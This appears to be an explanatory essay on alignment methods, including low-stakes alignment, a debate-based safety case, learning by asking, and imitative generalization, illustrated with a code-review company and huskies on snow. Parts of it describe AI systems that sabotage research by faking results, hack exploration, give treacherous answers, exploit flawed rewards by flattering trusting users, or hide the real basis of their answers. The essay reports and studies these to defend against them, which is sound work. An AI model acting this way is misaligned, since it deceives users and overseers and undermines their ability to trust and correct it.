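A rarer kind takes longer to learn, but the last column stays the same because 100 labels at a rate of 1% always correspond to 10,000 inputs. If the company notices the new kind, it could shorten the delay by spending a whole day's budget of 100 labels on that day's 500 new inputs and retraining overnight.

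Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes can do before retraining. Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. The systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources quickly. Under these conditions, developers don't have to anticipate difficult inputs. The model may do badly when its inputs change, but it adapts before the losses add up to much.

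Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that a single decision can make to the outcome, assuming the system behaves well at every later step. The second, k, is the delay: the developers can train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that is aligned throughout. If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. A delay twice as long doubles the limit.

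Because ρ is defined assuming good behaviour at every later step, the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, and training can reduce these one at a time. For convex losses, ordinary gradient-based training is known to meet a limit of this form. Christiano has no proof for neural networks, but he expects something similar as long as an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The calculation also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly and train on all of them. The company scores only 1% of its decisions, so its effective delay is longer.

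Much of code review is probably low-stakes. If the model approves 10,000 changes with confusing variable names, the company can clean them up later. But if it approves a single change that leaks the company's encryption keys, retraining won't make the keys secret again. The company could keep such changes away from the model, or hold approved code in a test system until the labels arrive. Holding it there makes each mistake easier to undo, which reduces ρ.

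Small mistakes can still add up to great damage. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards slow any big change, so things get worse through thousands of tiny changes, none of which people can understand. A comment on *low stakes alignment* claims that existing techniques have since more or less solved the low-stakes problem, though without a formal proof. This seems too optimistic for cases like Christiano's, where retraining can't help because people don't recognise the harm when they label it.

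### A safety case that depends on continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) base a longer argument on the low-stakes condition. In a safety case, developers give their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

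Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which of them wins. The safety case needs four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during deployment.
- The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

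The third claim depends on continued training. Debate evaluates every action the agent takes in use, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. Evaluating every action, rather than the company's 1% sample, is feasible because a model that simulates human judgement acts as the judge. A separately trained checker also debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

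For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error and ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 10, and the agent makes 2,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or 2 errors per run on average. If errors were independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run would be about 1 in 20,000. But an agent that made 10 errors in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average, and it could sabotage a fifth of the papers. The company therefore needs a reason to believe that errors don't cluster, as well as a low average error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, but it doesn't prevent coordination within one.

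Continued training can also weaken the fourth claim. As the agent becomes more capable, it may find ways to sabotage research with fewer actions.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument isn't strong with current techniques. A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Nobody can reliably rule this out yet. The researchers also expect difficulty getting human judgements without systematic errors, and continued training would teach the agent to exploit any that remain.

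In a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can do great harm, the third and fourth claims both fail. One idea is to evaluate candidate actions before the agent takes them, instead of correcting the agent afterwards. Another is to search for situations in which a model would behave badly and include them in training.

### Asking before acting

A model can also avoid some mistakes by referring inputs to the engineers instead of answering. This could shorten the 20-day delay. If the code reviewer detects that a kind of change is unfamiliar, it refers all 500 such changes to the engineers on the first day. The engineers can label 100 of them, as many as random sampling would yield in 20 days, while the other 400 wait.

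It is difficult to know when to ask the overseer. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the learner keeps many candidate models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. It gives each candidate a probability, which it updates whenever the demonstrator acts, and uses only the most probable ones. A candidate is in this group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.

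For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any candidate in the group assigns to it. Suppose three candidates put the chance that the engineer would approve a change at 90%, 80% and 60%. The lowest probability is 60% for approval and 10% for rejection, so the learner approves with probability 60%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks the engineer with the remaining 30%. If the candidates all gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

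Cohen and colleagues prove several results about this learner in a world that never resets. Let w be the probability the learner initially assigns to the true model of the demonstrator.

- The true model stays in the consulted group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this is 99.9%.
- The probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time.
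- As long as the true model stays in the group, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the learner in charge.

The third result is especially useful where a single mistake matters, because it doesn't assume any limit on how bad an event can be. But its bound on the event's probability falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

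The guarantee on asking is also weak in numerical terms. It limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to

number of actions × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³.

With two actions and the values above, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴. Each decision adds at most 1 to the sum, so the learner could query every code change the company will ever see without exceeding the limit.

Their simulation was far less demanding. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million candidate models and ran for 32,768 steps. It averaged 487 queries per run over 20 runs, and no client left. About three steps in eight involved a recommendation, so it made a query for roughly 4% of recommendations.

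In the simulation, one of the candidates was exactly right. The proofs also require this, but it will rarely hold for a real engineer. The developer must also choose α well below w without knowing w. The stronger results assume that the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A contributor who hides harmful code because a model is doing the review breaks this assumption.

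### Objections to learning by asking

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, describes a case in which the learner has to ask far too often. Suppose a million candidates are equally probable, only one is right, and on each decision a different wrong candidate disagrees with the others. Each question then eliminates just one candidate, so the learner may need almost a million questions. In general, the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, and w could be astronomically small for a model of a person.

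Cohen replied that this is unrealistic at the start of learning, when a single observation should eliminate a large share of the candidates. If each question removes half of them, a million candidates require only about 20 questions. The hard phase comes later, when the surviving candidates all predict the engineer well and some deliberately give wrong answers at moments they choose. The important quantity is then the probability of these treacherous candidates relative to the true one.

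Another commenter sketched a method for yes-or-no decisions by a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to the same question. Let m be an upper limit on the total initial probability of the treacherous candidates. The learner answers only if the candidates that favour one answer outweigh the others by more than m, or if all the remaining candidates agree. Suppose m is 0.1. If candidates with a total weight of 0.40 favour approval and 0.25 favour rejection, the learner approves, because approval would still outweigh rejection without the treacherous candidates. If the weights are 0.30 and 0.25, it asks the demonstrator. The number of questions grows roughly as log(1/m) + m/w.

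The first commenter accepted this as an answer for predictable demonstrators but still saw serious problems. The ratio m/w might be enormous. Practical training methods tend to find and run one good model, so running many at once could multiply the computation required by the same ratio. If many systems stop to ask at the same time, waiting may also be dangerous. In the company's case, a flaw in a widely used library might send every team's urgent repairs to the same few engineers.

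Developers can approximate the method by training several networks and asking the engineer when the networks disagree. But networks trained the same way often behave alike, and if all of them judge each part of a change separately, they will all approve the same faulty login change and the engineer won't be asked about it. The company should therefore spend part of its labelling budget on random checks of answers the model gave with high confidence.

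Other researchers have tried to reduce how often the learner interrupts the expert. Cohen and colleagues describe a method in which the learner starts asking questions when the predicted error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The expert answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

### When the engineer's answer is a guess

All of these methods treat the engineer's answer as correct. A random sample of D\* will include some changes like the 9,000-line payments change, and the model learns only to predict the engineer's guesses from these. DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every situation the model reaches. The guarantees of Cohen and colleagues compare the learner with the demonstrator, so they put no useful limit on how often the learner approves faulty payments changes if the engineer would often approve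 them too.

The engineer can mark such changes "could not judge", and the model can learn to refer them to a slower, more thorough review. This is useful as long as someone can carry out that review. In Christiano's forecasting case, people could transfer the lessons of D to D\* because they could absorb what was relevant in D. The company, by contrast, might have ten years of records showing which payments changes later caused faults. Those records could contain what the engineer needs to judge the new change, but nobody has time to read them all before giving a verdict.

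## Imitative generalization, step by step

Suppose the software company has records of 60,000 past changes to its payments system, showing which ones caused a fault within a year. An engineer who had studied them all might have noticed, for example, that changes to the code that retries failed payments often cause customers to be charged twice. But at two minutes per record, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

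The company could train a network on the records and use it on new payments changes, but the network's inductive bias would determine which lessons from the records it applied to them. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed having people decide this instead. A computer searches for a text, Z, that summarizes the lessons in the records. Engineers take Z as true and use it to judge a sample of new changes, and the company trains a network to imitate their judgments.

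In Christiano's forecasting example, D might hold billions of past cases, while the forecaster has time for only a few pages of background material. Those pages could contain a few models for extrapolating trends, some important assumptions and estimates of many quantities. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) gave a simplified account of the method, named it "imitative generalization", and called it a research proposal more than an algorithm.

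On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes explained why an overseer with AI help still needs something like Z. In Barnes's example, two AI debaters disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One has found from long experience that using conservation of energy tends to work better, and the other has found that adding up the forces does. To settle this, the judge would have to review all the problems they learned from, and do the same for every later question that depends on experience. Imitative generalization does this work in advance and stores the result in Z, which debaters can cite in later debates.

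### Recorded outcomes and overseer answers

The labels on the payments changes are recorded facts. The engineer didn't supply them and may have had no opinion about most of them. The last step is still ordinary distillation of an overseer's answers, and Z only makes the overseer better informed. If Z is too long for one person to read, the amplified overseer can have copies of the current model read parts of it.

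D can also consist of the overseer's own answers, such as the 20,000 verdicts on short code changes. An engineer who gave those verdicts already knows most of what they could teach, so Z would add little. Z adds more when the verdicts took time or expertise that the company can't provide for D\*. If forty specialists each spent weeks reviewing the service they knew best, Z could give a single engineer some of what the forty knew between them. It could also pass on any mistakes they shared. Recorded outcomes avoid this problem, although they miss faults that nobody traced.

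### The objective

Christiano chooses Z to maximise

log Prior(Z) + sum over (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, Z).

- Each pair (x, y) in D is an input and its label, such as a code change and whether it caused a fault.
- Z is a candidate set of background assumptions.
- Prior(Z) is the probability that the overseer gives to Z before seeing D. Its logarithm is the prior score.
- P(y | x, Z) is the probability that the overseer gives to label y for input x, assuming that Z is true.
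- The logarithms are natural. The log of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

The best candidate is Z\*. To see how the sum works, suppose 50 of the recorded changes altered the retry code and 15 of those caused faults. Without a warning in Z, the engineer gives each of them a 2% chance of causing a fault. With a warning, the engineer gives each a 30% chance. The warning changes the sum by

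15 × (log 0.30 − log 0.02) + 35 × (log 0.70 − log 0.98) ≈ 40.6 − 11.8 ≈ 29.

Adding the warning therefore raises the total unless it lowers the prior score by more than 29. The engineer only has to consider one record at a time, because each term of the sum concerns a single change.

### The procedure

If the search tries 1,000 candidates, the sum requires 1,000 × 60,000 = 60 million judgments. People can make only a tiny fraction of these, so developers train models to predict the rest. The procedure has six steps.

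1. **Train a model of the prior score.** People read candidate texts and judge how plausible they are without seeing the data. They may find it easier to estimate how many times more plausible one candidate is than another, and this is enough, because the search only compares candidates. The texts that people judge come from the same source as those the model will score, so the task is i.i.d. People decide what is plausible, and the model extends their judgments to similar texts.
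2. **Train a model of the overseer's answers.** A person sees one input x and one candidate Z, assumes that Z is true and gives a probability for each possible label. A model, f, learns to predict these probabilities. Developers draw the pairs of inputs and candidates at random from those that f will have to score, so this task is also i.i.d. People work out what Z implies about an input, and f extends their answers to other pairs.
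3. **Search for Z.** A computer adds each candidate's predicted prior score to the log probabilities that f gives to the recorded labels, and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This step uses only D, so nobody has yet carried any lesson over to D\*.
4. **Retrain both models as Z moves.** The search favours high scores, including scores that are too high because a model is wrong. Its candidates soon differ from the ones people judged, and the tasks in steps 1 and 2 stop being i.i.d. To restore the match, people judge a sample of the current candidates and developers retrain both models on the results. The models don't need to be accurate for every possible text, only for those close to the current Z.
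5. **Have people label a sample of D\*.** Developers draw the sample at random, and people label it with the help of Z\*. This is where the lessons of D reach D\*, and people do the generalizing. An engineer has to decide, for example, how a warning about retries applies to a payment service that is newer than all the records.
6. **Distil those labels.** Developers train a network on the labelled sample and use it on the rest of D\*. The two have the same source, at least until D\* changes, so the network generalizes only from some members of D\* to others.

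In Barnes's version of step 1, people choose which of two candidates is more plausible. A choice alone doesn't show how much more plausible that candidate is. The search needs this information because it adds the prior score to the fit with the data, and a prior score on the wrong scale would count for too much or too little.

Christiano trains a single f on inputs from both D and D\*, while Barnes uses a separate model for each. Either approach is fine. In a reply to a commenter, Christiano warned against training f on answers about D and then running it on D\*, since this would bring back the shift the scheme is meant to avoid.

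The scheme assumes that the models can learn to imitate people well from plenty of i.i.d. examples. Barnes notes that with weaker models, the result depends on both what people would conclude and what the models can learn. The final network also keeps the usual weaknesses of distillation. Christiano expects an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool it. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay that examines the scheme in detail, adds that a network with some other aim could imitate people only while doing so served that aim.

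### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photos of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. They have a set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky stands on snow. In the unlabelled photos, D\*, some huskies stand on grass. Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photos.

The following numbers are invented. D contains 1,000 photos, and the search compares two instructions:

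- Snow rule: if there is snow in the photo, the dog is a husky.
- Wolf-like-dog rule: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

With either instruction, labellers give the correct label an average log probability of −0.1 per photo, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%, so each rule scores −100 on the data. The labellers find the snow rule much less plausible because they expect a breed's name to describe the dog and not the background. Its prior score is −12, compared with −5 for the wolf-like-dog rule.

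Snow rule: −100 − 12 = −112

Wolf-like-dog rule: −100 − 5 = −105

The wolf-like-dog rule scores 7 higher than the snow rule, which makes it about 1,100 times more probable (e⁷ ≈ 1,100). Labellers who follow it will recognise a husky on grass, and the final network will learn from their labels. A network trained directly on D might have learned either rule.

Now suppose the snow rule fits slightly better, perhaps because some dogs are too far from the camera for labellers to make out their shape. An advantage of 0.01 per photo adds up to 10 over 1,000 photos. The snow rule then scores −90 − 12 = −102 and beats the wolf-like-dog rule by 3.

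More photos of the same kind would make this worse. The snow rule's advantage on the data grows with the number of photos, while its disadvantage in the prior score stays at 7. It takes the lead after 700 photos and would be ahead by 93 with 10,000. So even under a sensible prior, an instruction that leaves out a real pattern in D will score lower than one that includes it, given enough photos, however accidental the pattern is.

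The search needs to find a Z that uses both cues, and the wording of Z matters because two texts can use both cues in D but lead to opposite labels on D\*.

| Instructions | Fit with data | Prior score | Total | Label for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow means husky | −90 | −12 | −102 | Another breed |
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −100 | −5 | −105 | Husky |
| A husky is a wolf-like dog, and the huskies in D happened to be on snow | −88 | −9 | −97 | Husky |
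| A husky is a wolf-like dog that is standing on snow | −88 | −14 | −102 | Another breed |

The last two texts fit the data equally well, because the difference between them shows only in photos of huskies away from snow. The labellers know that a dog doesn't change breed when it walks onto grass, so they give the last text a lower prior score. The text that treats snow as a fact about the collection therefore has the highest total, if the search finds it. If the search doesn't find it, the snow rule ties for the highest total.

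Some candidates for Z would defeat the purpose. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. This would fit D as well as the network does, but people following it on D\* would only pass on the network's answers. The prior score has to heavily penalize such a Z, and the search has to find an alternative that expresses what the network learned in a form people can use. How well it can do this depends on the form Z takes.

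The scheme is for cases where the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from the examples they have time to see. Barnes acknowledges that real dog breeds don't require it, because the labellers could read a guidebook or study the labelled photos and make their own notes.

### One best hypothesis or a full posterior

The objective follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of Z after someone has learned from D:

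P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × Prior(Z) ÷ P(D).

P(D) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the labels are independent once Z and the inputs are fixed, log P(D | Z) is the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over D. Taking logarithms therefore gives Christiano's objective, and Z\* is the candidate that the overseer would consider most probable after reading all of D.

A commenter on Barnes's post asked why developers don't skip these steps and ask people directly what they conclude from D. The reply was that people can't read all of D, so they can't draw that conclusion. But they can judge how plausible a text is and what it implies about one photo or one code change, and a computer can combine millions of such judgments.

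Statisticians call the single most probable hypothesis the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. Using it alone can give a different answer from weighing all the hypotheses. Suppose that, after reading the records, the engineer would assign probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three sets of assumptions. The most probable set implies that a certain payments change is safe, and the other two imply that it will cause a fault. An engineer who used only the MAP estimate would approve the change, even though the probability of a fault across all three sets is 60%.

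Christiano and Barnes both say they don't intend Z to be a MAP estimate. Christiano wants it to represent a full posterior, meaning the whole range of hypotheses with their probabilities. In an epidemic forecast, for example, Z might give a range of 2 to 3 for the average number of people each patient infects, with every value equally likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* replies that Christiano also describes Z\* as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on past data. The essay says it is hard to see how anything other than a MAP estimate follows from what anyone has written down in detail, and it adopts that reading.

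The disagreement is partly about what to put into the formula. If each Z is one definite hypothesis, the formula gives the MAP estimate. If Z describes a probability distribution over hypotheses, the prior score has to change. Christiano and Barnes replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Z and the overseer's prior, which is 0 when the two are the same and grows as Z moves away from the prior. The score becomes

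sum over D of (average of log P(y | x, h) over the hypotheses h in Z) − KL divergence.

The divergence is a penalty, so it has to be subtracted from the score. Barnes's formula adds it, apparently by mistake. If the search can consider every distribution, the corrected score is highest when Z is exactly the posterior, which supports Barnes's claim that the scheme can match a correct Bayesian update.

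The match depends on how the engineer answers. Suppose ten recorded changes altered the same old module, and six of them caused faults. The engineer starts with two equally plausible hypotheses, that such changes cause faults 90% of the time or that they do so 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the records make the 90% hypothesis 9² = 81 times as likely as the other, so its probability rises to about 99%.

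To get this result from the score, the engineer has to judge each record under each hypothesis separately. Most people would naturally blend the hypotheses into a single probability. But if the score uses the logarithm of that probability, the best Z gives the 90% hypothesis only about 61%. Blending treats each change as if it could follow a different hypothesis, so the score is highest for a mixture whose overall fault rate is close to six in ten. Because neither hypothesis is right here, the mixture predicts future faults better, but it isn't a Bayesian update. A developer who wants a full posterior therefore has to specify how the overseer should report uncertainty.

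*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a small system that averages over hypotheses in this way. The system is tested on a game that people also play, in which the player sees a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers belong to the same hidden concept. A language model proposes up to 100 concepts in English, such as "powers of two". The system weights each concept by its prior probability and its fit with the examples, then takes the weighted average of the concepts' predictions.

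After Ellis tuned the prior to human judgments, the system closely predicted the average of eight people's answers on examples left out of the tuning. GPT-4's own answers differed considerably from people's. This is some evidence that developers can learn a prior from people and that this prior can differ from a network's. But the system checked each concept against the numbers by running a computer program, without asking people to apply the concept. "Powers of two" is also far simpler than the lessons of 60,000 payments changes.

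Developers could save effort by using a standard prior that prefers short hypotheses. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses a prior of this kind in a similar system. In the husky example, such a prior could favor the wrong hypothesis, because "snow means husky" is shorter than any good description of the dog.

### Why f must not learn from the recorded labels

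Developers train the model f only on people's answers, not on the recorded labels in D, even though training on those labels would make its predictions more accurate.

If the developers broke this rule in the husky example, the model would soon learn that the huskies in D stand on snow, and it would give the right label regardless of the instructions. Even the text "a husky is a small dog with short, smooth hair" would seem to fit the data well. All candidates would get nearly the same score on D, and the search would choose whichever one sounded most plausible. The labellers would then have to label D\* using a text that contained almost nothing learned from D, because the useful knowledge would be inside f.

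When f learns from the labellers, it has to predict that someone who believes the small-dog description won't call a large, fluffy dog a husky, so the description scores badly, as it should. Christiano made this point in reply to a commenter who wondered how to stop f from storing extra facts about the data. Storing such facts in f can't improve the score, because f is trained only to predict what people would answer. They can improve it only if they are in Z, where they change those answers. He also expects Z to stay readable, because its only purpose is to help people make predictions.

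The rule still applies when the overseer has AI help. Copies of f may read parts of a long Z and report to the person, but f still learns from the answers this process produces, not from what actually happened.

Developers can check whether f has picked up knowledge it shouldn't have by giving the labellers 100 photos along with the small-dog description and comparing their answers with f's. If f still labels the dogs on snow as huskies when the labellers don't, it is relying on something other than Z. This could happen even without a mistake in training, because f may start out as a language model already trained on text about huskies.

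The labellers mustn't find out the recorded labels either. In Barnes's version, people judge how plausible a label is for a photo, assuming Z is true. If they were asked only about the recorded labels, they might notice that these were always correct and stop relying on Z. Developers can prevent this by asking about wrong labels as well.

### An oracle that explains its predictions

A commenter on Barnes's post suggested a seemingly simpler scheme. Developers would train an oracle, a model that makes predictions and explains them, by rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. The commenter asked whether this differed in any important way from imitative generalization, since both combine accuracy with human judgments of plausibility.

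However, nothing forces the oracle's explanation to match how it reached its prediction. In the husky example, the oracle could recognise huskies by the snow, explain each answer by citing the dog's thick coat and pointed ears, and receive full reward on every photo in D. Given a husky on grass, it could then predict another breed and justify that with some feature of the dog too. The explanations would give the developers no warning, because the snow never appeared in them. In experiments, language models have similarly justified answers without mentioning that they had chosen them by position.

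In imitative generalization, people make the predictions by following the text Z, so a text about coats and ears scores well only if those features are enough for people to label the photos correctly. If the labels are predictable because of the snow, Z has to mention snow to benefit from it, and the labellers can then object to using it.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) shows how useful this can be. The researchers improved a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions and leaving its weights unchanged. They used three tasks whose rewards had flaws the model could exploit. In one, the model got a higher reward by agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users while correcting sceptical ones.

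The optimized instructions for this task described how to tell the two kinds of user apart and whose beliefs to confirm. Across the three tasks, instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described it openly. Cheating was mentioned less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned it through ordinary reinforcement learning. When a language model removed the exploitative parts of the instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real task improved.

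This setup differs from imitative generalization in two important ways. First, the search didn't use people's judgments of plausibility, so the bad instructions had to be removed afterwards. A few of the cleaned-up texts still led to some cheating through leftover phrases that didn't describe it, which suggests that a text can influence a model in ways a reader would miss. Second, a language model, rather than a person, followed the instructions. In an early version of one task, the model often left out the self-criticism it was supposed to write even before the optimization began, so the optimized instructions didn't need to mention this form of cheating. This is the same problem as knowledge hidden in f, and f avoids it only to the extent that f accurately predicts people.

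On two of the three tasks, none of the optimized texts achieved as high a reward as reinforcement learning, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. In June 2026, a commenter pointed out that the method resembles imitative generalization, but didn't know of any experiments on imitative generalization itself.

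## Choosing a form for the background assumptions and searching for them

The background assumptions, Z, have to contain everything from D that people will need when they label D\*. A few pages of text are easy to read but can't hold much, while a trained network can hold far more but is very hard for people to read. The proposed forms of Z make different compromises between capacity and readability.

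### The standard Z has to meet

Christiano wants the scheme to be competitive with a network trained directly on D. On new inputs from the same source as D, its predictions should be at least as good as the network's, and finding Z should be nearly as easy as training the network. If direct training gives better answers, a company has a good reason to use it instead, even if the scheme beats an unaided person. Barnes adds a safety reason in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A model that has learned information its overseer lacks can suggest plans that look good to the overseer but have serious consequences.

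The software company could test the predictions by holding back some of its 60,000 payment records. Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, the network catches 80% of the faulty changes and engineers using Z catch 65%. Then either Z lacks some of what the network learned, or the engineers can't apply it. But part of such a gap may be harmless. In the husky example, snow helps a network recognise huskies in D, so leaving snow out of Z lowers accuracy there, but snow wouldn't help on D\*.

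Training efficiency looks harder to match. Christiano expected that finding Z might be harder than training a network on D, and that f's task would be harder than an ordinary network's because f must predict how answers change with Z. Developers also have to improve Z and f together. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these problems, unless the problems turn out to be impossible.

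### A few pages of text

Developers train a network using a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Text has no gradient, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A search over texts therefore has to propose whole candidates and score them. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people write candidates, training a model to imitate them, and using this model to guide the search.

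Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes expects that explaining how to tell dog breeds apart is much harder than showing examples, though diagrams in Z would help. For that task, people can at least rely on their very good vision. It is less clear how written instructions could help anyone predict how a protein folds.

### A network with written annotations

Barnes's second form of Z is a neural network with notes about what its parts do. The notes might describe neuron 327 as detecting dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. A labeller assumes the notes are true, runs the network on a new photo and chooses a label based on which parts respond. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and it can start from a network already trained on D.

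The labeller doesn't need to know how every part of an annotated network works. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. If Z were only text, it would have to include instructions for finding edges by calculating with individual pixels, but with an annotated network the person only needs to know that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat have responded.

However, the notes may be wrong. Suppose one part of the network responds to snow, but its note describes it as a husky detector. Every husky in D is on snow, so a labeller who trusts the note gives the right answers throughout D, and this Z fits the data as well as an accurate one. But when the labeller gets a photo of a husky on grass, that part doesn't respond, so the labeller picks another breed.

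The prior score is meant to detect this, because the people who judge Z see the network's structure as well as the notes. In Barnes's example, they see that a snow detector can activate the husky detector without any input from ears, tail or coat, and they reject this as implausible.

The search might get around the objection by renaming the snow detector "fluffy coat". But the judges could look at what feeds into that part and find that it responds to white areas at the bottom of the picture. Hiding this would take another false note one level down, and so on until the parts are simple enough for people to check against pictures.

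In an invented example, two annotated networks each score −80 on the data. With this inspection, the one that uses ears and coat gets a prior score of −40 and the one with the mislabelled snow detector gets −55, so the first network's total is 15 higher. If the judges read only the notes, both networks would appear to contain a sensible husky detector. The networks might then get the same prior score, and the search would not favor either one.

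A real network has so many connections that inspecting it thoroughly would be a huge job. Barnes doesn't know what kind of annotations would let people understand a network well enough to use all its knowledge or judge whether it is plausible.

### A text too large to read

Christiano's original post also considers a Z the size of a library, or even trillions of words long. Another model would produce any part of this text on request, so nobody would write it out in full. Two AI debaters could cite the passages that matter for a given question.

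The simplest version of this model returns the word at any position in the text. Christiano thinks this is unlikely to work and prefers a tree, in which each item leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can read them directly. If a trillion-word text were divided into a billion passages of 1,000 words, and each item in the tree led to ten others, an engineer could get from the top to any passage in nine choices.

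To search for such a text, Christiano would give the model a second input, a compact code that determines which text it produces.

1. People, with help from AI, propose many candidate texts.
2. The model learns to produce texts like these, with a different text for each code.
3. Other models learn to predict the prior score and the overseer's answers from the code.
4. The search looks for the code with the highest total score.

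The search now adjusts perhaps a few thousand numbers instead of a trillion words. Christiano hopes that learning to imitate the proposals will be easy compared with the rest of the work, and that searching over codes will be easier than the corresponding search over networks.

This form can fail if a lesson in D is unlike anything people would propose, even with help, because there may be no code for it. Someone also has to judge how plausible the whole text is after reading only a tiny part of it, which may be the harder problem.

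### Whether D can be compressed

About a year after Christiano's post, a commenter asked whether the scheme assumes that D has a much smaller core containing its main lessons. Records of how the planets move have such a core, a few laws of physics that a person could read and apply to new cases. Without a core, people would need models to help them use a huge Z, and the commenter worried that these models would have to generalise from D to D\*.

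Christiano replied that a compressed version of D already exists in the weights of a network trained on it. Z only has to compete with that network, so he expected Z to be roughly the same size as the weights. Developers can train the helpers on both sets of inputs, as they can with f.

The commenter also asked why the overseer's helpers couldn't consult D directly for each question. Christiano answered that they would still have to work out what to do with D, at least as well as a network does in training. The commenter agreed that a compact Z would be better if one exists, because the lessons would then need extracting only once. For the company, that would mean doing the equivalent of 2,000 hours of reading once instead of repeating it for every payments change.

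But a Z the size of a network's weights isn't compact by human standards. If a network has 8 billion weights and each takes one word to explain, reading the explanation at 250 words a minute would take over 530,000 hours, or about 267 years of full-time work. For the time being, Christiano considered a person with plenty of time to study such a Z in detail.

The company's task may be easier than this suggests. Its 60,000 records, at 500 words each, contain 30 million words, far fewer than the number of weights in a large network. Most of what such a network represents comes from earlier training on other text, and an experienced engineer already knows some of it. Z would have to contain what can be learned from the records, plus anything from the earlier training that the engineer needs but doesn't already know.

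In the same exchange, Christiano said he had first imagined a Z much bigger than a network, with another model producing it on request, but now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the network trained on D. His main reservation was that this seemed very hard and might only restate the original problem, because people would still need a way to reason with what the network had learned.

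*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes two others who had similar doubts. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in 2022 that using the weights as Z was "a likely endpoint". Barnes said on AXRP that nothing the researchers had in mind seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right.

### Using a network as a microscope

If Z has to resemble a network's weights, the scheme comes close to microscope AI, a proposal by Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. In Barnes's summary, developers train a network and use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned. People then use this knowledge to do the task themselves, and nobody runs the network to make decisions.

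This has two safety advantages. The developers don't have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect each piece of knowledge before anyone relies on it. The team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of neuron visualisations from image networks, learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people can extract all the knowledge in a network.

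Microscope AI trains the network first and interprets it afterwards, whereas imitative generalization searches directly for something people can understand. If an ordinary network has learned to recognise huskies by the snow, interpreting it might reveal this and people could discard the rule, but they would still need a better one. In imitative generalization, the snow rule's low prior score would push the search towards a better rule before anyone labels D\*.

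Both approaches can work only if the network's knowledge has a form that people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to be the weights, imitative generalization may reduce to a version of microscope AI. A developer who accepts this might do better to work on interpretability directly.

### Searching for descriptions with gradients

Experiments so far have tested parts of the scheme on short texts. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, found a way to use gradients even though the final result is text. They describe a dataset with statements that are true or false of each item, such as "discusses the U.S. Election". The search works like this:

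1. A vector, or list of numbers, temporarily replaces each statement, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to fit the data.
2. A program sorts sample texts by how closely they match a vector, and a language model suggests statements that explain the order.
3. The program keeps a statement that fits well, then repeatedly finds the least useful statement in the list and replaces it in the same way.

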